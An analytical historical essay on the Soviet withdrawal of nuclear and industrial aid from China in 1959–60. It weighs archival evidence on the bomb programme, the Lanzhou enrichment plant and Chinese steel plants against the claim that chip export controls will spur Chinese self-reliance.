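# The Soviet withdrawal of aid and experts from China (1959–60) as a precedent for chip export controls

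## What Moscow promised and withdrew, and the argument drawn from it

The Soviet Union withdrew its help for China's atomic bomb programme in 1959 and 1960, but China still tested a bomb in October 1964. Critics of US limits on selling advanced computer chips to China cite this as a precedent. They argue that if a country refuses China a technology, China will build its own, and the country that refused will have no influence over the result.

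China and the Soviet Union were allies under a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance signed in 1950, and in the years that followed Soviet engineers designed most of China's important new factories. Moscow was slower to share nuclear technology. Stalin would extend Soviet nuclear protection to China but would not share the secrets of the bomb, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, at first took the same position. When Mao Zedong asked for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954, Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but offered a small research reactor.

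### From a research reactor to the 1957 accord

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces Soviet nuclear aid to China using Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. On 15 January 1955 the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party approved a nuclear weapons programme, code-named 02. Two days later the Soviet government announced that it would help China and several East European states with peaceful atomic energy. An agreement of 20 January covered the search for uranium in China, and another of 27 April promised a research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for experiments. From 1956 Chinese physicists also trained at a joint institute of the socialist countries at Dubna, near Moscow. All of this aid was officially civilian, but Mao intended from the start to use it for a bomb.

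Moscow dropped the civilian restriction in 1957. On 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on new defence technology (the 1957 accord), in which the Soviet Union undertook to help China build a complete atomic industry, including bomb production. It would provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints (the sample bomb), sell China uranium enrichment equipment, and supply uranium hexafluoride, the compound that an enrichment plant processes, so that the plant could start work. Enriched uranium and plutonium are fissile materials, either of which can form the explosive core of a bomb. The accord also covered sample missiles, the design of a test site and the training of specialists to run a test. A supplementary agreement of September 1958 set completion dates of 1959 or 1960 for the individual projects.

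By then the alliance was in trouble. In the summer of 1958 Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen, an island off the mainland held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Mao had told Khrushchev nothing about the operation beforehand, yet Khrushchev publicly promised nuclear protection for it. During the air battles a US-made Sidewinder, then a new type of air-to-air missile, came down unexploded on Chinese territory. Soviet advisers asked for it. The Chinese at first did not answer, then replied that they were still studying it, and Khrushchev retaliated by holding back material on the R-12, a Soviet intermediate-range missile. When the Sidewinder reached Moscow some months later, it was badly reassembled and missing its heat-seeking sensor.

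The sample bomb did not arrive. Soviet officials asked the Chinese to build a special storeroom for it, then found the storeroom insecure, then approved it. In October 1958 they promised delivery. According to an oral history in a Russian journal, the sample and its papers sat for about half a year in two or three sealed railway cars, under guard day and night, while nobody gave the order to move them. A deputy minister finally telephoned the Soviet party's Central Committee to ask what to do, and Khrushchev called a meeting at which he decided to keep the sample in the Soviet Union.

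### The letter of 1959 and the note of 1960

The Soviet leaders stated their reasons in the *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, which an embassy counsellor delivered to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, six days later. Most of the letter concerns the Geneva talks, where Soviet, American and British negotiators were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. They wrote that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that Moscow was giving China a sample weapon and design data, so Moscow would withhold both.

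Everything else was to continue. The Central Committee proposed to concentrate Soviet experts on building China's nuclear industry, "including the production of fissionable material", and described that industry as the basis for producing weapons. Soviet experts in China thought it would take at least two more years to produce the material, and the Central Committee reasoned that China had no use for the design data until then. The two parties could then decide "how we should jointly act". On its face, the letter postponed the question and did not cancel the accord. But the Central Committee added that once a test ban existed, a Chinese test would probably give the West grounds to abandon it, so an agreement at Geneva would have given Moscow a new reason to refuse.

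Later descriptions of the letter are harsher than its text. In August 1963 the Chinese government declared that Moscow "unilaterally tore up" the accord as a gift for Khrushchev to take to his talks with President Eisenhower in September 1959. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) quotes the statement at length. *The Soviet Union’s understanding and reaction to China’s development of atomic bombs* (Cui and Wang, 2025) paraphrases the letter as an announcement that nuclear aid must stop. It also reports that on 20 August 1959 Moscow formally cancelled its aid plan for the Chinese nuclear programme and dismantled an assembled bomb that it had meant to deliver. If so, Moscow cancelled the plan only two months after announcing a two-year postponement. But the cancellation cannot have covered everything, because Soviet specialists were still installing equipment at the uranium enrichment plant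 in Lanzhou the following summer.

In the second document, a note dated 18 July 1960, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing (1960) informed the Chinese government that Moscow was recalling all its experts and advisers, including military ones. The embassy blamed China's treatment of them and did not mention nuclear weapons. It said that Chinese officials had pressed on the experts a Russian-language anthology, *Long Live Leninism*, which attacked Soviet positions, and had tried to draw them into arguments against their own party. According to the embassy, the officials had also ignored the experts' technical advice and in some cases burned the documents containing it, and some experts believed that the Chinese were spying on them. The experts were therefore going home "in accordance with their own wishes". The embassy added that Moscow had offered to withdraw its experts in 1956–57 and again in 1958,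 and that China had asked to keep them both times.

The nuclear specialists had begun to leave before the note. Shen and Xia record that those at the Institute of Atomic Energy received recall orders in June, eight at a design institute in Beijing received theirs on 6 July, and five left Lanzhou on 8 July. All had gone by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them, although some left papers behind for their Chinese colleagues.

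Estimates of the number of Soviet specialists differ by source and by whom they include. Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, told East Germany's ruling party that there were "approximately 1500 specialists" in China, in all fields. Figures for the nuclear programme alone vary widely. A former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000 Soviet specialists in his ministry over the years, while Russian sources give 640. Cui and Wang write that 233 nuclear experts left in July 1960, but Shen and Xia give the same number for those who came to help design and build nuclear plants between July 1955 and the end of 1959. The number is very unlikely to be right for both groups. Only Khrushchev's figure covers every Soviet specialist in the country on the eve of the recall. Neither his letter nor the embassy's note mentions cancelled contracts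 or equipment, though deliveries also stopped.

### Why Moscow stopped

Shen and Xia explain both the help and its end by Khrushchev's position at home. In June 1957 he defeated rivals who had tried to remove him, and within days he sent a senior colleague to China, who secured Mao's backing. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow was willing to help with the new weapons. Two years later Khrushchev was secure and no longer needed to trade aid for support, and the shelling of Jinmen had convinced him that Mao was too reckless to trust with a bomb. The timing fits this explanation well but is the only basis for it, and Cui and Wang caution that the documents that would show why the Soviet leaders agreed in 1957 remain closed.

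Victor Gobarev, whose 1999 article Shen and Xia set out to correct, put more weight on fear. In his account Khrushchev helped China because he believed in world revolution, and stopped when he saw that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia reject the claim that revolutionary belief motivated the aid, but agree that fear played some part in ending it. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who later wrote about the programme, described a somewhat different worry, that China would drag Moscow into a war with the United States.

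Moscow's stated reason for withholding the sample bomb was the test ban. In its 1963 polemics, China accepted the link with Western diplomacy but called it a betrayal. The dates do not settle whether this was the real reason, because the stalling began in the second half of 1958, just after the Jinmen crisis and just as the test-ban discussions were getting under way. Moscow's other arms sales are more informative. In February 1959, with Khrushchev still angry about the Sidewinder, the Soviet government agreed to sell China naval vessels, two types of missile and the right to manufacture them. Shen and Xia take this as a sign that he meant the refusal of the sample bomb as a warning. The agreement would also fit a worry about nuclear weapons in particular, whether because of Mao or the Geneva talks. It fits less well with the idea that Khrushchev had no further use for Chinese goodwill.

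Cui and Wang add that Moscow also saw aid as a way to keep China militarily dependent and control the pace of its programme. They date Khrushchev's change of heart earlier, to the spring of 1958, when he forced out Nikolai Bulganin, who favoured handing over the sample bomb, and moved towards Anastas Mikoyan, who opposed it. But in a letter of 24 April 1958, which Shen and Xia found in the Chinese foreign ministry's archive, Khrushchev assured Zhou that the delivery would go ahead quickly. He may have been hiding his intentions, but the simpler reading is that he had not yet made up his mind. He had done so by the winter, concluding, according to his son's memoir, that unless relations improved, the Chinese should master atomic technology "the later the better". Of the motives on record, this wish to delay China comes closest to the purpose of an export control.

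### The precedent applied to chips

The United States and its allies use chip export controls to limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines and software for making them. The most advanced chips matter chiefly because developers need large numbers of them to train and run AI systems. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a think-tank analysis, the controls are meant to preserve American leadership in the industry, and governments have tightened them step by step. The Biden administration persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to join. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in April 2023 that the controls would stay "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance".

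Chan, Harburg and Mahbubani (2023), a university president, an investor and a former Singaporean diplomat, do not believe him. In *America Can't Stop China's Rise*, they describe the controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and they expect it to fail as similar attempts have. Washington restricted satellite technology in 1993, and China now has hundreds of satellites; it restricted access to GPS in 1999, and China built its own navigation system. They also cite the Soviet case. Moscow withheld nuclear weapons technology, China launched its own "Manhattan Project" in the early 1960s and tested a bomb in 1964, and "Russian nuclear leverage over China ended that day." They write that the American chip bans are pushing the Chinese to become self-sufficient "far earlier than they would have otherwise". This is the spur claim, that being denied a technology makes a country develop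 its own sooner or better than it otherwise would have.

The claim predates the recall. On 3 July 1960, two weeks before the embassy's note, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's advanced weapons work, reported to Mao that the Soviet Union was choking off key technology. Nie (1960), in *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology*, wrote that the pressure might "become the impetus for developing our science and technology", and compared it with the time when a Nationalist minister withheld the communist army's pay and the troops learned to feed themselves. He also conceded that self-reliance would sometimes cost more money and take more time, which later users of the precedent tend to leave out. He still wanted China to draw on foreign technology, and advised it to keep asking for what Moscow had promised and to step up the collection of scientific intelligence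 from capitalist countries.

Chinese writers still tell the story in much the same way. In *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields*, an article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Jiao and Sun (2025) recount the recall and quote Mao, who called Khrushchev's refusal to provide advanced technology "excellent!" because such a gift would have been a hard debt to repay. Their subject is Two Bombs, One Satellite, the later Chinese name for the programme that produced the country's nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and first satellite. They conclude that China must be self-reliant in strategic fields, which now include artificial intelligence and microelectronics, but they do not mention the chip controls.

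A commentary on Huanqiu, the website of the party newspaper Global Times, comes closer to making this argument. *当年被两大国“卡脖子”,中国人靠什么造出了原子弹?* ("When two great powers had them by the throat, how did the Chinese build the atomic bomb?") appeared in October 2018, on the anniversary of the test. It recalls the departure of the Soviet experts, describes the weapons as research that pressure had "forced out" of China, and calls for the same spirit against America's current hold on core technologies. It does not mention chips by name either.

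Official praise for the old weapons programme differs from an appeal to the Soviet withdrawal, because one can admire the programme as a model of national effort without believing that Khrushchev's refusal caused it. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center* (2018) records that in the spring of 2018, after Washington had banned sales of American parts to the telecoms company ZTE, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in technology and celebrated China's Cold War achievements. The South China Morning Post's *Back to the future of self-reliance for China’s military technology* likewise reported that he invoked past scientific successes. The economist Keyu Jin (2022) also used the programme as an example of national effort when she wrote that the American limits had backfired and that China was now pursuing technology with an intensity unseen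 since Mao committed himself to nuclear weapons.

People who expect the controls to backfire or leak can cite precedents other than the Soviet withdrawal. In *没有退路就是胜利之路（上）*, the political scientist Wang Shaoguang compares China's chip shortage with the rubber crisis that the United States faced in the Second World War, which gave rise to the modern synthetic rubber industry. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) turns to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It argues that such regimes expand until enforcement weakens and members defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The leakage argument is separate from the claim that controls spur domestic production, since a country that can still get the goods has less reason to make them.

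### What the argument assumes

The argument from the Soviet case to chips rests on four premises. The first is that Moscow's refusal created China's resolve to build the bomb. Chan and colleagues date the bomb project to the early 1960s, after the refusal, as this premise requires. But the Chinese leadership approved the programme in January 1955, more than four years before Moscow withheld anything it had promised. A defender could still argue that the refusal strengthened an effort already under way. Shen and Xia go about that far, writing that the cut-off "may even have reinforced" Mao's determination. For chips, another possible mechanism has little to do with national resolve. Lu, in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, argues that the controls make it easier for Chinese chip companies to decide to buy from one another.

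The argument also assumes that China then succeeded alone. Jiao and Sun insist that the country received no core technology from abroad, yet in the same article they quote Nie's recollection that the Soviet side had supplied many of the key technologies for making nuclear weapons. Even if the work after 1960 was wholly Chinese, the date of the test proves only that denial failed to stop China. Denial may still have slowed the programme. The claim that it spurred China on holds only if the bomb came sooner or turned out better than it would have with Soviet help.

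A third assumption concerns the loss of leverage. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal of the sample bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the project and left Moscow with nothing to bargain with. He thus places the loss in 1959, when Moscow refused the bomb, whereas Chan and colleagues place it in 1964, when the project succeeded. The difference matters for designing export controls because, on Brezhnev's view, a supplier has influence while it can still threaten to withhold something and loses that influence by carrying out the threat. The Sidewinder affair slightly supports his view, since China handed over the missile, though late and incomplete, after Khrushchev had held back the R-12 material.

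Finally, the precedent applies only if chips are enough like the bomb. Few who cite it argue that they are. Chan and colleagues rely on the length of their list, and Jiao and Sun on the shared label of a strategic field. The Huanqiu commentary, however, argues that any blockade is temporary because the laws of nature are open to everyone and a foreign power can block only particular inventions and products. That may well be right about the physics, but how long a blockade stays effective depends on how hard the products are to make.

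## What the archives show about the bomb programme

The Soviet Union delivered a large part of China's nuclear industry before it withdrew, including most of the machinery that enriched the uranium for the 1964 bomb. The hardest years of work came after the Soviet specialists left. Chinese engineers still had to finish the enrichment plant, learn to make the gas it ran on and design the bomb, and they did much of this during a famine.

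### What Moscow had delivered

The Soviet Union and China signed six nuclear agreements between 1955 and 1958. Two covered uranium prospecting and mining, two covered the building of nuclear plants, one covered nuclear physics, and the 1957 accord covered weapons. A former official of China's nuclear ministry told Shen and Xia that the agreements together covered nearly every step from mining the ore to exploding a device.

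The promised research reactor started up in June 1958, and Soviet engineers also supplied the cyclotron. Neither could lead directly to a bomb. *Reconsidering “Eternal Brotherhood”* (Ichikawa 2019) quotes a letter of April 1954 in which the heads of the Soviet nuclear programme recommended exporting such equipment and estimated that it would yield at most five grams of plutonium a day. A bomb needs several kilograms. The equipment was more useful for training. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Vorobyev led a team at the main Chinese physics institute from May 1957 to November 1959. The institute's former head recalled that the number of nuclear physicists there grew from about 60 to 6,000 in that time, though the 6,000 probably includes technicians and other staff. Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist who worked at the joint institute at Dubna, said of his Soviet colleagues, "Whatever we didn't know,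 they would tell us."

Moscow was more guarded about weapons, but it shared some knowledge and equipment. In the summer of 1958, Evgeny Negin and other designers from Arzamas-16, the Soviet weapons laboratory, taught Chinese specialists how to detonate and assemble an atomic bomb. Their superiors allowed them to describe only a design from 1951, and each lecturer could cover only the part he had worked on. In December 1957, two trains of 60 railway cars had brought R-2 rockets and related equipment, and 103 Soviet specialists came to teach Chinese troops to use them. The Soviet army had already retired the R-2, an improved version of Germany's Second World War V-2. Qian Xuesen, who ran China's missile academy, called it a teaching tool that would help China to "avoid detours".

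The most valuable deliveries went to the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang 2017) reconstructs the plant's history from Chinese sources. The Chinese delegation that went to Moscow in April 1956 did not plan to ask for such a plant, which would be expensive and use huge amounts of electricity, but it changed its mind during the talks. The Soviet side was surprised, but after two days it offered equipment that it had just retired. In May 1958 Moscow promised to deliver 13 batches of diffusers, the machines that enrich the uranium, from that September into 1959. According to Ichikawa, Soviet engineers also dismantled an electromagnetic separator in Moscow, with 250 tons of magnets, and sent it to China.

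Nie Rongzhen complained that Moscow wanted China to copy third-rate or outdated equipment. The retired diffusers, the retired missile and the 1951 bomb design support his complaint, but old equipment was good enough for a first bomb.

The counts of Soviet nuclear specialists (233, 640 and more than 1,000) differ mainly because they cover different people. The figure of 233 covers those who helped to design and build plants. It probably leaves out the weapons lecturers and the geologists, 43 of whom arrived in 1958 alone. The Russian figure of 640 covers everyone who assisted the nuclear programme, and the vice minister's recollection of more than 1,000 may include short-term visitors.

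### What was missing, and how China supplied it

Moscow had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960, nine were complete, nine had to close because Soviet equipment and materials had not arrived, and the other twelve were neither complete nor closed. Even where the machines had arrived, Chinese engineers often had not mastered the technology and had to start over.

The Lanzhou plant was more complete than most. An official Chinese history of 1987, translated by the US Foreign Broadcast Information Service as *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), describes it as "basically completed" when the Soviet side withdrew, with a fairly full set of equipment. The history celebrates self-reliance, which makes its acknowledgement of the Soviet contribution somewhat more credible. Zhang's dates show that installation was still unfinished. Workers finished the main building on 18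 December 1959 and installed the first diffusers nine days later, after the nuclear ministry had ordered them to hurry so that they could learn as much as possible before the Soviet experts left. They did not finish installing the machines until November 1962.

The plant used gaseous diffusion. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon needs about 90 per cent. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical but slightly heavier, so a plant has to separate the two by weight. Engineers combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, heat it into a gas and pump it against a porous barrier. As *Gaseous Diffusion Uranium Enrichment* explains, the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The gas that passes through goes on to another barrier, and the rest goes back to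 an earlier one.

Each stage enriches the uranium only slightly. A molecule containing uranium-235 weighs 349 units and one containing uranium-238 weighs 352. Average speed is inversely proportional to the square root of weight, so the lighter molecule is faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. Even if every stage achieved that full gain, enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235 would take nearly 1,700 successive stages.

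The barrier is the hard part because its pores must be so narrow that molecules pass through one at a time, or the gas flows through without separating. A factory has to produce large areas of barrier with even pores, and the material has to survive years of contact with a highly corrosive gas. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, concluded in a 2009 study that Moscow had not transferred the advanced technology of the diffusion plant or its barrier. China's first enriched uranium therefore probably passed through barriers supplied with the Soviet machines, but Chinese laboratories had to work out how to make new ones. They evidently succeeded, since China began building a second diffusion plant in 1966 and opened it in 1970. Improved barriers later raised capacity at Lanzhou by 26 per cent.

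Uranium hexafluoride gas was a more immediate problem. Moscow had promised the first supply, and in June 1960 it refused to explain how to make it. Chinese chemists set up a small production line near Beijing with two simple furnaces, each two metres high, while builders worked on a full-sized plant elsewhere. People in the programme called this "riding a donkey in search of a horse". The small line produced 3.4 kilograms in a test in October 1960 and had made 18.5 tons by October 1963, enough to start the enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The operators at Lanzhou, who had no experience of such work, spent months treating kilometres of pipe with fluorine so that the gas would not react with it. They started the first group of machines in April 1963 and obtained 90 per cent enriched uranium on 14 January 1964.

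Work on the bomb itself began in early 1960. The designers chose implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the uranium until a chain reaction starts. They knew the outline from the Soviet lectures, and according to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*, Chinese teams also pieced together documents that the departing specialists had shredded. But they had to work out the physics themselves, through more than a year of repeated calculations and through explosives tests on a firing range near Beijing that they borrowed from army engineers. By the end of 1962 they understood how the explosion would compress the uranium. A workshop made the first uranium core in May 1964, and China tested the bomb on 16 October.

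The supply of enriched uranium seems to have determined how fast the programme moved, since the designers had solved the main theoretical problems a year before the Lanzhou plant produced any. If so, the Soviet refusal to supply a sample bomb, the best-known part of the story, mattered less than the loss of uranium hexafluoride gas and engineers.

### Did the refusal create the resolve?

From the start, Mao was prepared to do without Soviet help. At the January 1955 meeting that approved the programme, he welcomed the help but added, "We can also achieve success even if we do it ourselves." In October 1956 Nie told his missile specialists that their research would go ahead "with or without the Soviet aid".

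Nie's statement gives some support to the claim that refusal spurred China to develop its own missiles. China had just asked Moscow for comprehensive help with missiles and been offered little more than training, including places for 50 students. Nie's staff responded by proposing an independent missile programme. But Nie plainly regarded self-reliance as the second-best option. His staff also proposed to go on negotiating, because they thought that with so little help China would need seven or eight years even to start serious missile work, and a year later Nie went to Moscow and signed the 1957 accord.

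After the Soviet letter of June 1959, the leadership committed itself more firmly to working alone, and the programme took a new name, Project 596, from the letter's year and month. In July the premier, Zhou Enlai, told the heads of the nuclear ministry that China would start from the beginning on its own and planned to take eight years. The ministry turned this into a timetable of three years to make a breakthrough, five to master the technology and eight to have bombs in stock. The first test came in 1964, five years and three months after Zhou's statement. This was roughly on schedule rather than early, because the eight-year target was for a stockpile.

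The Soviet withdrawal changed the order of work more than the level of ambition. The uranium plant at Lanzhou was far ahead of the plutonium reactor, where builders had done little more than dig the foundations and pour the concrete base, so the nuclear ministry suspended the reactor and put all its effort into uranium. In July 1961 the party's Central Committee ordered other ministries to hand over 86 senior scientific and industrial staff, along with factory managers, schools, a mining team and a sanatorium. It also classified all the nuclear ministry's freight as military transport. Mobilisation on this scale might well speed up a programme.

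But the bomb was already a priority before the break. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, which credits the programme's success to its politics and management, quotes July 1958 guidelines under which all other projects would "have to take second place". It also reports that the state's science budget grew more than sixfold, from about $15 million in 1955 to just under $100 million in 1956, when Soviet help was still growing. Besides the break, the official history cites the economic difficulties of the early 1960s as a reason for concentrating on one route. Those difficulties forced China to cut construction and to leave a planned nuclear submarine out of its building plans.

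### How long was the delay?

In their letter of June 1959, the Soviet leaders passed on their experts' view that China needed at least two more years to produce fissile material, which meant mid-1961 at the earliest. Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium about two and a half years later than that. As a rough estimate, China could have tested a bomb in the spring of 1962 if it had produced fissile material by mid-1961 and the remaining steps had taken nine months, as they did in 1964.

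The withdrawal probably caused less than two and a half years of delay. The experts gave two years as a minimum, and the work was already running late while they were there. The supplementary agreement of 1958 had set completion dates of 1959 or 1960, yet Lanzhou installed its first diffuser only in the last week of 1959. Moscow was by then slowing its deliveries, so some of this lateness may also count as denial. However, the estimate could be too low, because the Soviet leaders were arguing that China did not need the bomb data yet, which gave them a motive to make fissile material sound further off than it was.

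The famine makes the estimate much less certain. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise at high speed and collectivise farming, began in 1958 and led to mass starvation in the years when the Soviet specialists were leaving. People in the nuclear programme starved too, although the programme fared better than most. Soviet advisers could not have fed the workforce, so the programme would have lost some of this time even if they had stayed. A delay of one to two years seems a reasonable guess, but the famine and the withdrawal happened together, and nobody can separate their effects with confidence.

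Even the high estimate is consistent with Aleksei Brezhnev's judgement that the refusal came too late to stop the project. By June 1959 China had a working reactor, hundreds of trained people and an enrichment plant under construction. The Chinese also had the year between the letter and the recall to learn what they could at Lanzhou.

Brezhnev's other point, that Moscow lost its leverage through the refusal, is harder to accept, because Moscow had got little in return while it was providing aid. According to the memoirs of Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing, the Soviet Union asked China in 1958 to support a ban on producing and testing nuclear weapons, and China did not reply. When Moscow asked in 1959 for China's view on the spread of nuclear weapons, the Chinese answered curtly that they expected the equipment they had been promised. Still, in 1959 Moscow had not yet supplied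 the hexafluoride or finished Lanzhou, and China badly needed both. Moscow therefore had something to bargain with until the summer of 1960, although it had never used such aid to much effect.

### Two verdicts on Soviet aid

Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements. Ichikawa presents the Soviet record as evidence against the official Chinese account, in which Soviet aid was so inadequate that China built the bomb by its own efforts. On 3 October 1964, less than two weeks before the test, Khrushchev told Japanese politicians that China would be able to explode a bomb because the Soviet Union had supplied equipment and taught the Chinese how to do it. He also said that Moscow had kept no secrets, but the restrictions on the lecturers show that this was untrue.

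*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that the programme did not depend on Soviet aid, which was limited and in the longer term a hindrance. It relies mainly on the study by Liu and Liu, who found that Moscow supervised construction of the research reactor but never handed over the initial designs it had promised. They also concluded that China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left.

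Neither finding shows that the aid was unnecessary. According to the official Chinese history, as quoted by Ichikawa, the Soviet side was responsible for the first stage of the reactor's design. Both accounts could be right if Soviet engineers designed the reactor but kept the drawings, and China got a reactor in either case. If China was on course in 1960, that was partly because the diffusers had already arrived. Shen and Xia also cite Liu and Liu for the more balanced finding that Moscow transferred advanced technology in some areas, such as the reactor, and withheld it in others, such as the barrier.

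The evidence from Lanzhou favours Shen and Xia on the date. Chinese engineers needed more than three years to get the plant running, even though the building was up and most of the machines had been supplied. They would surely have needed longer if they had also had to design and build the machines. China could still have built a bomb eventually without Soviet help, and Shen and Xia do not claim otherwise.

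### The hydrogen bomb and the satellite

The later achievements of Two Bombs, One Satellite are better evidence of what China could do alone. Moscow had supplied no details of a true hydrogen bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), China first considered building one in about 1960, when work on the atomic bomb had only just begun. Chinese physicists first studied a layered design, about which they had limited Soviet information, and found that it could not practically reach the power they wanted. In late 1965 a group under Yu Min worked out a different design, in which a small atomic bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. China tested a full-scale version on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic explosion, which is faster than any other country has made that step.

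China launched its first satellite in April 1970, almost exactly when Nie had forecast. In his July 1960 report, he had suggested that China might reach space after ten years of quiet work. That would be half the time the Soviet Union had taken after its own revolution.

Both projects still depended on earlier Soviet help. The enriched uranium in the hydrogen bomb came from Lanzhou, Soviet engineers had helped with the plant that made its fusion fuel, and China's rocket engineers had started with the R-2. The designs were Chinese, however, and show that a country can go well beyond what a foreign supplier taught it.

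The archives are weaker evidence for the claim that the withdrawal spurred China's bomb programme. Soviet leaders had refused to share any atomic bomb more advanced than the 1951 model, and they never offered a hydrogen bomb. China would very likely have had to design these weapons itself even if the alliance had survived, so its speed in doing so is little evidence of the withdrawal's effect.

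## What happened to civilian factories and electronics

China gave the bomb programme priority for money and engineers, so its success is a poor guide to how other industries coped after the Soviet experts left in 1960. Steel plants whose staff had received Soviet training kept improving for forty years, while plants that had received only Soviet machines lost their advantage within twenty years. Chinese laboratories designed computers and chips after the split with the Soviet Union but made few of them, and by the late 1970s China's electronics industry was far behind Japan's.

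### Steel plants with and without Soviet training

The 156 Projects were large industrial plants that the Soviet Union agreed to help China build in the 1950s. The final number was 139, nearly all in heavy industry, and together they cost the equivalent of about 45 per cent of China's 1949 GDP. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2026), Giorcelli and Li used the projects to separate the effect of Soviet machines from that of know-how, the practical skill that Soviet experts passed on by working with Chinese staff. They concentrated on steel, which received 45 per cent of the investment, and used internal annual reports to track 304 plants from 1949 to 2000.

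Moscow had planned to give these plants its best machinery and about three years of training. Soviet experts were to teach engineers science and planning, supervisors quality control, and technicians how to run the new equipment. Almost everything arrived late, so the plants opened with old Chinese equipment in the meantime. When the programme stopped in July 1960, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

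Luck largely determined which plants missed out on Soviet equipment and training. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment in the Soviet Union, and translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were meant to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, and the Soviet training team reached Baotou but had to go home before it got to Tangshan. The steel specialist Gardner Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s. He found careful quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous share of their output. Taiyuan was still running on equipment that reminded him of the 1930s.

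Giorcelli and Li compared each plant with its own past and with the other plants in the same year. In simplified form, their equation is:

log output = plant effect + year effect + β × machines + γ × training + error

The plant effect captures lasting differences between plants, and the year effect captures changes that affected all of them in a given year. β measures how much more a plant produced with Soviet machines than with neither machines nor training, and γ measures how much training added to that. Giorcelli and Li estimated both for each year, from five years before the help arrived, or was due to arrive, until forty years afterwards. The comparison is fair only if the three groups would otherwise have developed alike. Nobody can prove that, but the groups had developed in the same way over the previous five years, and they had similar workforces, locations and planned deliveries.

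Soviet machines alone made no clear difference for the first two years, probably because the workers did not know how to run them. After seven years, plants with only the machines produced 12 per cent more steel than plants with neither machines nor training. The advantage then shrank, and after twenty years it was no longer statistically significant. Training added 7.9 per cent to output within two years, 19.1 per cent within twenty and 48.7 per cent after forty. Productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour, equipment and materials, rose almost as much, by 46.4 per cent after forty years. More limited data for all industries show the same pattern. In 1985, value added was 41.5 per cent higher at firms that had received both machines and training than at firms that had received only machines.

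The trained plants did better partly because Soviet experts had taught them to sample molten metal during production, which cut the time for a chemical test from 50 minutes to two, and to service furnaces before they broke down. The trained plants also opened technical schools and research laboratories. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China was largely closed to foreign technology, they developed a modern steelmaking process that blows oxygen through molten iron, and they replaced their ageing Soviet equipment with newer furnaces. Plants with Soviet machines but no training were no more likely to make either change than plants with no Soviet machines or training.

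The plants that innovated most in isolation were the ones that had received the most foreign help. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that isolation spurs innovation, at least for individual plants. The plants that had received nothing from Moscow had the strongest reason to improvise, yet their output stayed mostly flat. The gap between them and the plants that had received only Soviet machines closed mainly because the machines aged.

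The study cannot show whether the break spurred or slowed Chinese steelmaking as a whole, because the year effect would absorb any burst of national effort or slump that affected all 304 plants equally. The study also does not measure the shock of losing experts halfway through training, because most plants without training had never had any. The recall interrupted training at only nine plants, which had already completed at least 32 of the planned 36 months, and Giorcelli and Li count these as trained. No plants received training without machines, so the effect of training alone is unknown. Managers also had reasons to exaggerate their output, although the factories that bought the steel could check what arrived.

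### What caused the collapse of 1960–61?

The Chinese leadership at first blamed the Soviet Union for much of the damage to the wider economy. It made this case most fully in a letter to Moscow of 29 February 1964, published in *Seven Letters Exchanged Between The Central Committees* (Foreign Languages Press, 1964). According to the letter, the Soviet side withdrew 1,390 experts from more than 250 enterprises and institutions, tore up 343 contracts and cancelled 257 scientific and technical cooperation projects, all within a month. Construction stopped at some sites, some factories and mines could not start production on time, and the country suffered "enormous losses".

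The claim is plausible for heavy industry, and Clark's description of Tangshan shows how such a loss could affect a factory. It is much weaker as an explanation of the general collapse, because grain production began to fall in 1959, the year before the recall, and Soviet engineers did not run China's farms. The letter does not mention the Great Leap Forward, but it accuses Moscow of taking advantage of "serious natural disasters", so by its own account the crisis had begun before the experts left.

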